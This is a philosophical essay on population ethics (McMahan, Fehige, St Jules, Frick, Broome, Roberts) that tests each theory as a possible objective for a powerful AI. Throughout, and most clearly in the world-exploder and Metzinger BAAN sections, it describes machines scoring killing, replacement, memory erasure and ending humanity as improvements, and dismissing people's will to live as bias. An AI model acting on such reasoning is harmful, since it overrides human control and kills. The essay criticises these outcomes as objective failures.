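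Bradley defends the result that McMahan finds incredible, arguing in *The Worst Time to Die* (2008) that death is typically worse the earlier it comes. One of McMahan's own cases gives Bradley some support. In it, a fetus will die painlessly unless someone treats it. If treated, it will suffer for a few weeks, live through some neutral years, and then have many happy ones. On McMahan's account, the fetus has almost no stake in that distant happiness, but he suspects that most people would think we ought to treat it.

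The discount has another drawback for a designer, because the machine could weaken the ties itself. It could erase Ana's memories, desires and character, and then kill her with little counted against the killing. If the machine scores the whole plan by the interests Ana has beforehand, it will reject the plan, since losing her mind takes away nearly everything she has a stake in. But if it recalculates after the erasure, her death counts for as little as a newborn's. Like the machine that counts whoever is alive at the time, it needs a rule that fixes the date at which interests are measured.

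### People whom present preferences leave out

Timmerman prefers the deprivation account to categorical-desire views. It has the practical advantage of counting the satisfaction of preferences people don't have yet but would come to have, like Luna's love of poetry. The table compares the deprivation account with an objective that counts only what people now want from the future. The man in the table is a depressed forty-year-old who wants nothing. If he lived, he would have one bad year worth −0.5 and then thirty-nine good years worth 0.5 each. The woman is someone whom the machine has talked out of wanting to live. Her remaining thirty years would be worth 0.3 each because she would still enjoy her friends and her garden. Both have a tie of 0.8 to their futures.

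| Victim | Loss, present preferences only | Loss, deprivation account | Loss, with McMahan's discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 0 | 40 | 4 |
| Depressed man | 0 | 19 | 15.2 |
| Woman persuaded to die | 0 | 9 | 7.2 |

The man's case is the clearest. To protect him, a designer needed a reason to count the preferences he would have after recovering but not those of a person the machine might create. The deprivation account gives a reason, which is that he already exists and the good years would be his. McMahan's discount makes this reason more precise. If the man recovers, he will remember this year and have much the same character, so he has a large stake in recovering even though he doesn't care about it.

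The newborn is a harder case. McMahan calls an interest dependent when it will exist only if we make a certain choice. A newborn's adult interests depend on our not killing it, just as a new person's interests depend on our creating that person. If the newborn's tie to its adult self is very weak, its death is close to never coming into existence, and McMahan says this outright about death just after a life begins. A designer who wants infants to have strong protection for their own sake should therefore leave out the discount and accept that a newborn's death then counts for more than a teenager's.

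On this account, the machine has a reason not to kill the woman only if her remaining years would be good. If it also talks her out of her friendships and her garden, those years may have no value, and killing her would then count as no loss. As with the erased memories, the loss does count if the machine compares its entire plan with leaving her alone from the start.

### No loss for people who are never created

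The account assigns no loss to people who never exist, because there is nobody to be deprived. But never creating them could still make the world worse, even if it is worse for nobody. Broome compares a couple's decision not to have a child to the shortened book, which is shorter although no page has fewer words. Whether the world is worse needs a separate argument, which the deprivation account doesn't claim to give.

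These losses make a bad objective on their own. Suppose a machine's only goal is to minimize the total amount of good life that people lose by dying. Everyone who is born will die some day, probably with some good years still possible, and will add to the total, while someone who is never born adds nothing. The machine would therefore prevent births, for the same reason that a machine minimizing frustration would. The objective is flawed because it counts what people lose by dying but ignores what they gain by living.

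### Losses that newcomers make up for

Counting the gains as well brings replacement back. Suppose the machine kills ten people aged 40 who each had forty good years left. They lose 20 each, or 200 altogether. It then creates ten newcomers who will live for eighty years at 0.5. They gain 40 each, or 400 altogether, so the score rises by 200, even though the newcomers are no more satisfied in any year than the people they replaced. (Creating them and sparing the ten would score higher still, so again the ten are in danger only if they are in the way.)

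The formula has worked correctly. It counts a serious loss for each victim, but other people's gains cancel that loss in the sum. This can happen even without newcomers. If killing Ana would let the machine give somebody else fifty more years at 0.5, that person's gain of 25 would outweigh Ana's loss of 20.

McMahan argues that we shouldn't treat a loss to an existing person and a missed gain to a possible one as equal. Suppose you could either save a 60-year-old stranger, who would then live to 80, or, with the same sacrifice, arrange for a person who will live to 80 to come into existence instead of a different person who would die at 60. Each act adds twenty years of good life. Parfit's No-Difference View implies that you have equally strong reasons to do either, but McMahan expects most people to think there is more reason to save the stranger, because failing to do so would be worse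 for him.

A designer could follow McMahan by giving extra weight to losses suffered by existing people. With a weight of three, the ten victims' losses come to 600. Ten newcomers gain only 400, but sixteen gain 640, which is enough to make up for the losses. Any finite weight only raises the number of newcomers required.

McMahan doesn't think that losses explain everything that is wrong with killing. A man who will die tomorrow whatever happens, and who will spend today lying in bed, loses almost nothing if someone kills him painlessly now. Yet killing him seems seriously wrong. McMahan explains this by saying that the killer fails to respect him as an autonomous person. Weighting the man's loss by three would hardly help him, because the weighted loss would still be very small. In his case the limit is in the deprivation account itself, which measures how bad a death is for the victim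 and not how wrong it is to kill.

### Refusing more life

An old woman with a clear mind has decided, over several years, that she doesn't want treatment for her heart. Treatment would give her five more years, most of which she would enjoy. If the machine measures the value of her life by pleasure, as Bradley does, it will calculate that refusing is worse for her, and it will treat her against her will if it can do so without causing her much distress. Measuring by preferences helps somewhat, because her unmet wish to go untreated lowers the value of each extra year, but enough small satisfactions could still outweigh that wish.

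Philosophers disagree about which judgment should prevail when someone's wishes change. McMahan discusses Ronald Dworkin's example of an intellectual who signs a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever develops dementia. Later she has dementia, is content, and falls dangerously ill. Dworkin thinks her earlier judgment gives her a continuing interest in dying, which outweighs her interest in more contented days. McMahan finds it equally plausible that surviving is now in her interest, though it was not irrational for her to try to prevent it. McMahan's discount would make the contented years count for little when she signs the document, because she is only weakly tied to the person who would live them. It would reduce the weight of the coming year much less for the woman with the weak heart, because she will be nearly the same person then.

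Changing how the machine adds up different people's losses wouldn't help the woman with the weak heart, because only her own life is at stake. The machine can use the account to work out how good her remaining years would be for her, but not whether she may turn them down. A designer could add a rule that the machine must respect refusals, but the depressed man and the woman whom the machine persuaded would refuse too. The machine can't tell which refusals to respect from the size of the loss, because a man of forty who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, after years of thought, may lose exactly as many good years as the depressed man.

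## Is a satisfied preference better than no preference at all?

The deprivation account counts Luna's missed years of poetry as a loss on the assumption that coming to want something and then getting it would have been good for her. The German philosopher Christoph Fehige (1998) rejects this assumption in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*. He supposes that how good a world is depends only on which preferences exist in it and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He then argues that, other things equal, a satisfied preference is as good as no preference, and a frustrated one is worse than either, a view he calls antifrustrationism. If he is right, a machine has no reason to create contented people, or to spare Ana for the sake of anything she would only come to want later.

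### Kate and the red tree

Dietz, in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (2023), quotes one of Fehige's examples. We paint the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red, and we give Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. Kate now has a satisfied preference that she didn't have before. Fehige asks whether we have done her a favour, and it is hard to see how we have. Derek Parfit had a similar case, in which an injection makes someone wake up every morning with a strong desire for more of a drug, and she can satisfy it at once. If every satisfied desire were a benefit, the injection would make her much better off.

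The Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Antifrustrationism* quotes Fehige's conclusion that "we don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." Karlsen's *Is God Our Benefactor?* (2013) quotes Fehige's moral version of the point: "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers."

The examples are a little unfair, because a red tree is of little use to anyone. Dietz mentions a more appealing case from Heathwood, in which you introduce a friend to a hobby or dish she comes to love. Most people would call that a benefit. An antifrustrationist can say that the hobby serves something she already wanted, such as company or relief from boredom, and often that will be true. But someone who cares about almost nothing does very well by Fehige's measure, because she has few wishes that could go unmet. Dietz points out that her life seems to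 lack something important.

Fehige's antifrustrationism does better with a case Dietz uses to test such theories. A hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, it seems clear that giving her the book now would. Antifrustrationism explains both judgments. She scores 0 if she never has the wish or if she has it and gets the book, and −1 if she has it and doesn't get the book. So there is a reason to give her the book but no reason to hypnotize her first.

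The philosopher Connie Rosati, whom Dietz also discusses, holds that what is good for a person must suit her. If a neurosurgeon gives Ana new wants and then satisfies them, the results suit her only because the neurosurgeon has altered her to fit them. Under antifrustrationism, a machine that rewired people to want whatever they already had would not benefit them by satisfying the new wants. Under the lifetime rule, their old wants would still count as unmet.

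### Total satisfaction minus the number of people

If person i has a lifetime satisfaction of sᵢ, and so a frustration of 1 − sᵢ, a machine that minimizes frustration maximizes

the sum of (sᵢ − 1) over everyone who ever lives = U − N,

where U is the total satisfaction and N is the number of people who ever live. If the machine can't affect N, subtracting it makes no difference, and minimizing frustration leads to the same choices as maximizing satisfaction. The two objectives come apart only when the machine can affect how many people there will be.

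| Plan for the ten people | U | N | U − N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Kill them | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| Kill them and create ten newcomers at 1.0 | 13 | 20 | −7 |
| Kill them and create ten newcomers at 0.9 | 12 | 20 | −8 |

Replacement was the great danger of maximizing U. On Fehige's view, replacing the ten never scores higher than leaving them alone, however many newcomers the machine creates, because even a perfectly satisfied newcomer adds nothing. The view also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since adding lives that are barely worth living lowers the score. According to Karlsen, Fehige adopted the view because of general reflections about the concept of welfare, not because it avoids that conclusion.

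### Three options for one preference

Michael St Jules, who writes about ethics and animal welfare, tried to derive antifrustrationism from a weaker idea that he takes from the philosopher Johann Frick. The idea is that a preference gives us a reason to satisfy it, but no reason to bring it into existence. Suppose a machine could create a boy, Leo, who would want to play the piano. It has three options, which differ in nothing else that matters:

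- A: create Leo and give him a good piano.
- B: create Leo and give him a piano with half its keys missing.
- C: don't create Leo.

If the machine chooses B, Leo will want a better piano, and the machine could have given him one, so B is a mistake. If it chooses A, he has what he wants. If it chooses C, his preference doesn't exist, so it gives no one a reason to object. A and C are therefore permissible and B is not. St Jules then assumes that every permissible option is better than every impermissible one, and that this ranking still holds when the list of options changes. It follows that C is better than B even when A is unavailable, so having no preference is better than having one that is only partly satisfied.

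The derivation assumes that the ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on what else was available, which is known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose there are no good pianos, so the machine can choose only between B and C. If it creates Leo, it can't give him anything better, so both options are acceptable by St Jules's own reasoning about permissibility. He concludes that C is better only by carrying over the ranking from the case with the good piano. Someone could reply that the machine neglected Leo only in that case, because a good piano was available.

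It is also doubtful that a permissible option must be better than an impermissible one. You could promise a friend a full day's help with moving house and give it, promise a full day but leave at noon, or promise nothing and stay at home. Only leaving at noon is wrong, but it may still give your friend more help than staying at home.

If we grant St Jules both assumptions, A and C are both permissible, but that doesn't make them equally good. A machine that gives every outcome a number can't represent that distinction. If it treats the lack of a reason either way as a tie, it ends up with Fehige's view.

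### Where should zero be?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on St Jules's post that the reasoning works just as well in reverse. A suffering mind has an interest in not existing, a joyful mind has an interest in existing, and if there is no mind, there is no interest either way. So we should either not care whether new minds exist, or weigh the two kinds of interest against each other and find a zero point in between. To conclude that creating minds can only be bad, we would also need to assume that unfulfilled interests are bad and fulfilled ones aren't good. Christiano thinks this assumption is just a decision to put zero at complete fulfilment.

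The zero point, c, works like the score a designer gives to people who never exist, so creating someone with satisfaction s changes the total by s − c.

| Newcomer's satisfaction | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | +0.9 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| 1.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 | 0 |

Setting c at 0 gives the AI credit for any satisfaction at all. Setting it at 0.5 amounts to subtracting frustration from satisfaction, and setting it at 1 gives antifrustrationism. Christiano objects that nothing in the idea of a preference requires us to set c at 1.

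St Jules answered that he had argued for the extra principle, not just assumed it. Denying it, he said, would mean that an interest could be a reason for its own existence. He compared interests to promises. Being able to keep a promise is no reason to make it, but knowing that you would break it is a reason not to. Similarly, having the right equipment for Everest gives you no reason to climb it unless you want to.

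Comparing preferences to debts works well for preferences that feel like demands, such as hunger or a craving for a cigarette, but less well for preferences people are glad to have. A father who loves his daughter and sees her thrive doesn't usually think of this as a debt he has paid off.

Other commenters appealed to how pleasure feels. Suffering comes with a need for it to stop, but happiness may not come with a need for more. One noted that some sleeping pills produce intense comfort, but people who take them still let themselves fall asleep. Another had tried to stay awake to enjoy the feeling, but the effort spoiled it. This is some evidence that a contented person can lack further pleasure without being frustrated, though it doesn't show that contentment is no better than never having existed.

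### A thousand good years and an hour of boredom

Another critic of St Jules's view described a person who lives very happily for a thousand years, apart from one hour of boredom. Most people think this life is much better than no life. Antifrustrationism ranks it slightly below no life, because it contains one small unmet wish and the view gives no weight to the thousand years of happiness.

Fehige's way of assigning utility implies that a satisfied preference is no better than no preference at all. As Karlsen explains, Fehige gives the maximum utility to anyone whose preferences are all satisfied, but also to people who never exist and to things without preferences, such as a stone or a chair.

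St Jules replied that every theory of population ethics has results that most people dislike. Views that count satisfied preferences as good lead to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is that a world of very happy people can be worse than a world of terrible lives together with an enormous number of lives barely worth living. He said that choosing between these unwelcome results is a judgment call.

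His critic thought a better view was possible, because antifrustrationism has a version of the same problem. Suppose a machine must create either one tormented person with a frustration of 0.9 or a thousand people who are blissfully happy except for a frustration of 0.001 each. The thousand people's frustrations total 1.0, which is more than 0.9, so a machine that minimizes total frustration creates the tormented person.

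One way to avoid this is to stop simply adding. St Jules mentions a formula based on the work of the philosopher Erik Carlson, though he doesn't endorse it in particular. It lists people from worst off to best off and gives each a smaller weight than the one before:

u₁ + r·u₂ + r²·u₃ + …, where r is between 0 and 1.

Here u is a person's frustration written as a negative number. If r is 0.5, the thousand happy people score about −0.002 and the tormented person scores −0.9, so the machine creates the thousand. But the weights shrink fast. If ten people are already in torment, adding an eleventh lowers the score by only about 0.0009, while creating a single happy person with a frustration of 0.001 in an empty world lowers it by 0.001. The critic added that a view on which satisfied preferences count as good could use a similar device to avoid its own repugnant conclusion, so the device gives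 antifrustrationism no advantage. The long, happy life with its hour of boredom would remain a problem, because it involves only one person.

Karlsen accepts antifrustrationism's view of creation and applies it to God. God would have deprived no one by creating nothing, but harms any beings he creates who suffer. Karlsen concludes that if antifrustrationism is correct, the idea of a benevolent Creator is incoherent. A machine with the power to create people would be in much the same position, except that billions of people would already be alive.

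### Does the view recommend killing?

Antifrustrationism can count death as bad for the person who dies. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that the view allows for harms that don't affect anyone's experience, so it fits the intuition that premature death can leave us worse off. Under the lifetime rule, killing Ana leaves her wish to live unmet, so the machine has a reason not to kill her.

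But if Ana lives, she will also form new wishes, and some will go unmet. Suppose she now has ten equally strong wishes about her future and would form a hundred more over the next forty years.

| Unmet wishes | If the machine spares Ana | If it kills her |
|---|---|---|
| Of the ten she has now | 2 | 10 |
| Of the hundred she would form later | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 10 |

The machine kills her, although she would have got nearly everything she wanted. It counts the ten disappointments against sparing her but gives no weight to the ninety later wishes that would have come true. If her wish to live is five times as strong as her other wishes, the total against killing her rises from 10 to 14, and the machine spares her. Whether she survives therefore depends on how strongly she wants to live and how many disappointments lie ahead.

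St Jules accepts the general form of this result. He says antifrustrationism sometimes favours leaving an existing interest partly unmet over satisfying it and thereby creating a second interest that will be partly unmet. He doesn't regard this as overriding anyone's interests for the sake of something new, because the second interest would have been real if we had chosen the other way. This defence is not very reassuring when the existing interest is in staying alive.

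People with few wishes about the future are in the most danger, as they were when the objective counted only present preferences. Dietz's examples are a newborn infant, a carefree teenager and a heartbroken lover. For the infant, the first row of Ana's table would be empty, so a single later disappointment would be enough to make killing score higher, unless the parents' wishes outweighed it.

David Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), which builds on Fehige's paper, makes a distinction that seems to help. According to Karlsen, Benatar separates a life worth continuing from a life worth starting, and thinks that most lives are worth continuing from the point of view of the people living them but that none are worth starting. These views are consistent, because a woman can regret that she was ever born and still have plans she would hate to leave unfinished. Like Nagel's remark about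 Beethoven, the distinction gives a designer a reason to score death differently from never existing. In Ana's case, though, the objective reflects the distinction only while her present wishes outweigh her future disappointments. A designer who wanted Benatar's verdict in every case would have to add a rule against killing.

An AI that killed everyone would also prevent the frustrations of everyone who would otherwise have been born. R. N. Smart's 1958 reply to Popper described a "benevolent world-exploder", a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everybody alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so a ruler whose only aim was to minimize suffering would have a duty to use it.

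An antifrustrationist ruler would count the explosion as worse than Smart's ruler would, because it thwarts people's wishes to live, but the births it prevents can make up for that, as they did with the ten people and their descendants. On the same figures, making up for eight billion deaths would take six billion prevented births, or less than fifty years of births at the present rate of roughly 130 million a year. Again, the ruler could usually do better still by preventing the births and killing nobody.

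The philosopher Simon Knutsson replies that Smart's argument gives us no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which faces parallel cases. Traditional utilitarianism also recommends killing everyone if replacing them with happier beings would increase total wellbeing, as in the ten-person case. This is a good reply when comparing theories, but it is less comforting to someone choosing an objective for a machine, because it shows only that the alternative is dangerous too. The world-exploder also needs only a weapon, whereas a machine that increases total wellbeing by replacement must be able to create a great many happy beings.

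St Jules thinks there are good reasons not to act on such conclusions, including the value of cooperating with the many people who would object. That is sound advice for humans, but a machine that could defeat all opposition would need their cooperation much less.

### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that stops trying to maximize happiness because it has come to understand us better. It surpasses humans in every field, including moral reasoning, and people accept it as an authority on ethics. It is altruistic and gives good political advice. Metzinger also stipulates that it fully respects the values we gave it, so there is no alignment problem.

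One of those values is to maximize happiness in all sentient beings, so the machine studies how happy they are. It finds that their lives contain far more suffering and frustration than they could discover themselves, because evolution has built self-deception into their nervous systems. Hardly any biological creature reaches even a neutral balance of happiness and suffering. The machine also finds that suffering is more than the opposite of happiness, because it comes with an urgent need for change and a feeling of losing control. We dimly recognize this when we think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a happy person happier.

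The machine infers from this that we implicitly value minimizing suffering above happiness. It decides that it ought to minimize pain, unpleasant feelings and "consciously experienced preference frustration". It knows that nobody can suffer from their own non-existence, so it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet. It also knows that people can't accept this because of what Metzinger calls existence bias, a tendency to do almost anything to prolong our own existence. The story ends with the machine deciding to act benevolently.

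Metzinger uses the story to show that a machine could arrive at anti-natalism, the view that coming into existence is bad, for purely ethical reasons. He doesn't predict that the scenario will happen or assign it a probability. He adds that anti-natalists generally don't call for killing anyone. They think people should stop having children and humanity should peacefully end its existence. He does expect that people would immediately declare war on such a machine.

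The peacefulness doesn't follow from the machine's goal, however. The goal is to minimize the frustration that people consciously experience, and someone killed painlessly in their sleep experiences none. Respect for existing people's rights would have to come from the machine's other values. The idea of existence bias makes this more worrying, because under the lifetime rule Ana's wish to live is the main reason not to kill her, and a machine that dismissed that wish as a bias might give it no weight.

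Metzinger acknowledges that the story depends on the empirical premise that sentient beings suffer much more than they realize, and that this premise might be false. It is less clear how much the story depends on it, because he leaves open whether the machine would give absolute or only relative priority to avoiding suffering. If the priority is absolute, a single bad day in an otherwise happy life is enough to count against creating that life, and the premise is hardly needed. If the priority is relative, so that suffering only gets extra weight, the machine has to know how much suffering there is. Metzinger also suggests that we might make the premise false for ourselves, perhaps with the machine's help, if meditation, new drugs or brain technology could make the good in our lives outweigh the suffering. Wild animals would still suffer.

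The machine's claim that non-existence is in the interest of future beings is also odd, because if the machine succeeds, there will be no such beings to have that interest. Karlsen cites the philosopher Krister Bykvist, who allows that non-existence can be good in the sense that it prevents things from being bad for someone. But Bykvist denies that this is a benefit, because there would be nobody to enjoy it.

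In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, the center's researcher Lukas Gloor sees merit in the idea of existence bias and many reasons to think that reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness. His main objection is that the thought experiment doesn't specify enough about how the machine works. There is probably no single correct way to teach an AI ethics, so its conclusions depend on choices its creators make at the start. If it learns values from what people actually choose, it will never conclude that they are biased in favour of existing. It could instead work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, but there are many ways to resolve the conflicts within a single person's values, and they can lead to different answers.

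Gloor infers that the machine could reach a conclusion most people strongly reject only if its creators had allowed for that possibility. People might accept the conclusion if the machine could persuade them by argument alone, without trickery. If it couldn't, they would have to decide whether to trust the method they gave it or their own view of which outcomes are unacceptable. Gloor also thinks Metzinger leaves out something very important by considering only suffering and happiness, because people have life goals and find meaning in them. A climber may want to keep climbing despite fear and aching muscles, and Gloor says it would be extremely uncooperative to object to a future that included such pains.

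He proposes that altruists aim for a future that has the broadest possible support, comparatively little suffering, and safeguards against catastrophic failure. He says the need for broad support most probably rules out universal anti-natalism, but not the use of technology to abolish suffering in ourselves or our descendants. That need would no longer rule out a peaceful end to humanity if nearly everyone came to agree with Metzinger's machine.

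## Is there any reason to create people who would be glad to live?

Metzinger's machine could end humanity by preventing births, and antifrustrationism would justify this. Most people find that hard to accept. Many of them still think we have no duty to bring happy people into the world, but an objective based on this milder view can also lead a machine to prevent every birth.

The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this idea in 1973, in a line Elliott Thornley quotes in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." In 1981 Jeff McMahan named a broader view the asymmetry. On this view, we have a strong moral reason not to create a person whose life would be worse than no life at all, but no reason, or only a relatively weak one, to create a person whose life would be worth living.

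Almost everyone accepts that we have reason not to create people who would be miserable. If a couple know that any child they conceive this year will live briefly and in constant pain, they have a strong reason to wait. The claim that we have no reason to create people just because they would be happy also fits how most people judge one another, since few would criticize a couple for staying childless when they could have had a happy child. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would make a woman called Eve pop into existence and live sixty happy years, without making anyone else better or worse off. If you don't press it, Eve will never exist, so she can't complain that you didn't.

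Public policy seems to follow the same pattern. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, quotes John Broome's observation that people saved by safer roads have descendants whose combined wellbeing is far greater than their own. Yet nobody counts those descendants when valuing road safety. Broome spent almost fifteen years arguing against neutrality about creating people and admits that he still feels drawn to it.

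Some people don't find the asymmetry intuitive. Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, cites an experiment by Dean Spears in which nearly three-quarters of participants said there are reasons to create people just because they would be happy. Aaron thinks confounding factors make the result invalid, but supporters of the asymmetry still can't defend it just by saying it's obvious.

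### Why would misery count and happiness not?

Suppose a man's life will be neutral overall unless you interfere. You have a reason not to add terrible things to it and a reason to add wonderful ones. Now suppose he doesn't exist yet and you are deciding whether to create him. According to the asymmetry, you have a reason not to create him if his life would be terrible, but no reason to create him if it would be wonderful. The familiar idea that avoiding harm matters more than giving benefits can't fully explain this. As Frick points out, it doesn't explain why a benefit should count for so much less when we give it by creating someone.

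Narveson's explanation was that a miserable child can complain that we created her, whereas a happy child we didn't create can't complain of anything. Timothy Sprigge replied that a happy child we do create has reason to be grateful. If a future complaint can count against creating one child, it is unclear why future gratitude can't count in favour of creating another.

Changing which people the machine counts doesn't help much either. If it counts only people alive now, it is neutral about creating happy people, but also about creating miserable ones. Counting whoever will actually exist gives the right answer in both cases, but fails when the machine must choose between two bad lives. Frick imagines that we must create either J, who will suffer for 25 years, or K, who will suffer for 50. If we create J, only J counts, so we should have created K. If we create K, only K counts, so we should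 have created J. A machine with this rule would judge either choice wrong, even though creating J is obviously less bad.

The simplest way to program the asymmetry is to count bad future lives against an option and ignore good ones. McMahan shows the danger with a case in which we can populate a distant planet with a great many people, most of whom will have good lives, though statistically some are certain to have bad ones. Suppose there would be a thousand people, 990 with a lifetime wellbeing of 10 and ten with −10. The machine would score populating the planet at −100 and leaving it empty at 0, so it would leave the planet empty. It would do the same if there were a billion happy people for each miserable one, and the same reasoning applies to the next generation on Earth.

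### Promises we needn't make

Frick's defence, whose later version is *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (Frick 2020), begins with the claim that people's wellbeing matters because people matter. Frick thinks we get this backwards if we treat wellbeing as a good to be produced, and see making Ana happier and adding another happy person as two ways of producing it. Frick argues that other values don't work this way either. We should treat one another justly, but it would be absurd to have children so that there could be more just dealings between people. And being able to keep a promise doesn't give us a reason to make it, as St Jules also argued.

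Frick thinks you have a reason to ensure that, if you create someone, their life is at least worth living. You can comply by creating nobody, or by creating someone and giving them a good enough life. If the person would be miserable whatever you did, you could comply only by not creating them, so you have a reason not to. If they would be happy, you could comply either way, and you have no reason to prefer one over the other. Once the person exists, you can comply only by making their life go well. Killing them wouldn't help, because you would still have created them.

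Frick's reason covers the whole conditional, so you have it before you create the child. If you acquired it only afterward, you would have no reason beforehand to avoid creating a child with an incurable and agonizing disease.

Frick also wants to solve the non-identity problem, which many person-affecting views have failed to solve. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, illustrates it with a woman called Clare. If she conceives now, her child will have a disease that causes no trouble until it kills the child at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But conceiving now is worse for nobody, because the first child's life would be well worth living and that child would never exist if she waited. The problem also arises for whole societies. A cheap energy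 policy that causes deadly floods centuries later will also affect who meets whom and therefore who is born, so the people who drown would never have existed under a safer policy.

Parfit compares Clare with Sarah, whose children would all have the same disease. Most people think it is permissible for Sarah to have a child. Clare and Sarah would treat their children the same way, so whatever is wrong with Clare's choice must concern the other child she could have had.

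Frick answers with the Selection Requirement, under which anyone who is going to create one of two people has a reason to create the one whose life would go better. It gives no one a reason to have a child in the first place. Similarly, a climber who is going up Everest anyway should take the better of two oxygen masks. So Clare should wait, Sarah may have her child, and both may stay childless. This matches what most people think about all three choices, which few earlier theories did.

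### Chappell's three criticisms

Richard Chappell thinks Frick's paper may be the best existing defence of the asymmetry, but that its central arguments fail. One of them is that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable containers for wellbeing. Chappell replies that a utilitarian can care about each person's wellbeing separately, for that person's sake, and still think it good to create more people. Parents who love each of their three children as individuals may want a fourth. A defender of the asymmetry can agree and still hold that we owe wellbeing only to people who exist at some time, but that claim needs its own argument.

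Chappell's most important criticism concerns that argument. Frick allows that we can have a reason now to avoid an outcome in which Leo, the boy who might want a piano, exists and is miserable, even if Leo never exists. Chappell argues that, by the same logic, we can have a reason now to bring about an outcome in which Leo exists and is happy. Frick points out that if we don't create a happy Leo, nobody exists for whose sake we could regret it. Likewise, if we don't create a miserable Leo, nobody exists for whose sake we could be relieved, yet no one concludes that preventing his misery doesn't matter. Chappell thinks Frick reaches an asymmetry by considering only what could count against an outcome, and not what could count in its favour.

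A defender's best reply is that beneficence is about meeting claims. If Leo exists and is miserable, we have failed to meet a claim of his. If he never exists, no claim of his goes unmet, and we deserve no credit for creating claims just to meet them. This explains why only failures count, but it assumes that beneficence works like a debt. Chappell denies this, because he thinks valuing people includes being glad that they have good lives. He finds it disrespectful to compare people to promises, since keeping a promise achieves nothing, as far as promising goes, beyond not breaking it.

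The defender has a better answer to the charge of disrespect, which is that the comparison with promises concerns what creators owe, not what people are worth. Once you have kept a promise, you don't have to do anything more to fulfil it, but Frick holds that once someone exists, there is always some reason to make their life better, however good it already is.

Chappell's remaining criticism concerns the Selection Requirement, under which we compare how fully each possible person's standard of wellbeing would be met. A worm might reach 100% of the wellbeing a worm can have and a human being only 99%, but that is no reason to create the worm. Frick can avoid this result by measuring all lives on one absolute scale with no upper limit. Chappell thinks this fits badly with the rest of the theory, because a happy chicken's life isn't regrettable just because it lacks the richness of a human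 one. If a preference-based machine measures satisfaction from 0 to 1, a creature with a single easy wish scores 1, and under the Selection Requirement the machine should create such creatures rather than people.

Other critics also doubt that the theory supports the asymmetry as well as Frick hopes. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider it more plausible than previous accounts but dispute how much it explains. Aaron argues that comparisons with promising and justice do not support the asymmetry over the view that happy and miserable lives both count. Frick never promised a conclusive argument, and the theory is still useful if you already accept the asymmetry, because it shows how to combine the asymmetry with a sensible answer about Clare.

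### Broome's three options

Broome's argument against neutrality can be made with just one possible child. Suppose the machine can leave Leo uncreated, create him with a lifetime wellbeing of 5, or create him with a wellbeing of 10, and nobody else is affected. If neutrality means that creating a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before, then both worlds with Leo are as good as the world without him, and therefore as good as each other. But the world where his wellbeing is 10 is better, because he is better off in it.

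A machine that gives every outcome a fixed number has this problem, because its number for the world without Leo can equal its number for Leo at 5 or its number for Leo at 10, but not both.

One could instead treat neutrality as mere permission, which leaves the worlds with and without Leo unranked. This avoids the contradiction, but then harming an existing person may not make the outcome worse if a new person is created at the same time. Suppose Ana's wellbeing is 10 if the machine doesn't create Leo, and still 10 if it creates him at 5. Under another plan, Ana drops to 9 and Leo is at 10. That plan is better than creating Leo at 5, because Leo gains 5 and Ana loses only 1. If not creating Leo were better than the plan that harms Ana, it would also be better than creating him at 5, which neutrality rules out. So the machine can't rank not creating Leo above creating him and harming Ana.

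Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, accepts that Broome's argument defeats unrestricted neutrality and proposes a restricted version. On this version, creating Leo leaves things neither better nor worse only if no other available outcome would be better for him. Roberts holds that a person suffers a loss whenever they could have been better off, but that the loss counts only in outcomes where they exist.

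| Outcome | Leo's loss compared with 10 | Loss that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Leo never exists | 10 | 0 |
| Leo exists at 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leo exists at 10 | 0 | 0 |

The world without Leo is therefore as good as the world with Leo at 10, and both are better than the world with Leo at 5. St Jules ranked the three options with the pianos in a similar way, but Roberts, unlike St Jules, lets the ranking depend on which options are available. If Leo could never have more than 5, creating him at 5 would involve no loss and would be as good as not creating him.

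Frick objected that an earlier version of this view gave no good reason for treating losses and gains differently. Roberts replies that the distinction is at least morally relevant. She gives the example of a kitten she is holding, and says she couldn't make up for mistreating it by creating twenty happy kittens. The example is convincing about kittens that already exist, but it doesn't show that the happiness of the other twenty counts for nothing. Someone who gave their happiness a small weight could agree that twenty are too few to make up for the mistreatment.

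Roberts responds to McMahan's planet by considering each possible person's prospects before anyone creates the colonists. On the earlier numbers, each has a 99% chance of a life at 10 and a 1% chance of a life at −10, which gives an expected wellbeing of 9.8. We would happily let parents take a gamble like that for an existing child. On Roberts's view, this makes it permissible to populate the planet, without assuming that happy people make up for miserable ones. But Roberts still ranks the world in which ten people turn out miserable below one in which the planet stays empty. A machine that compares final outcomes would use this ranking and ignore the gamble.

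### Does the asymmetry leave extinction unexplained?

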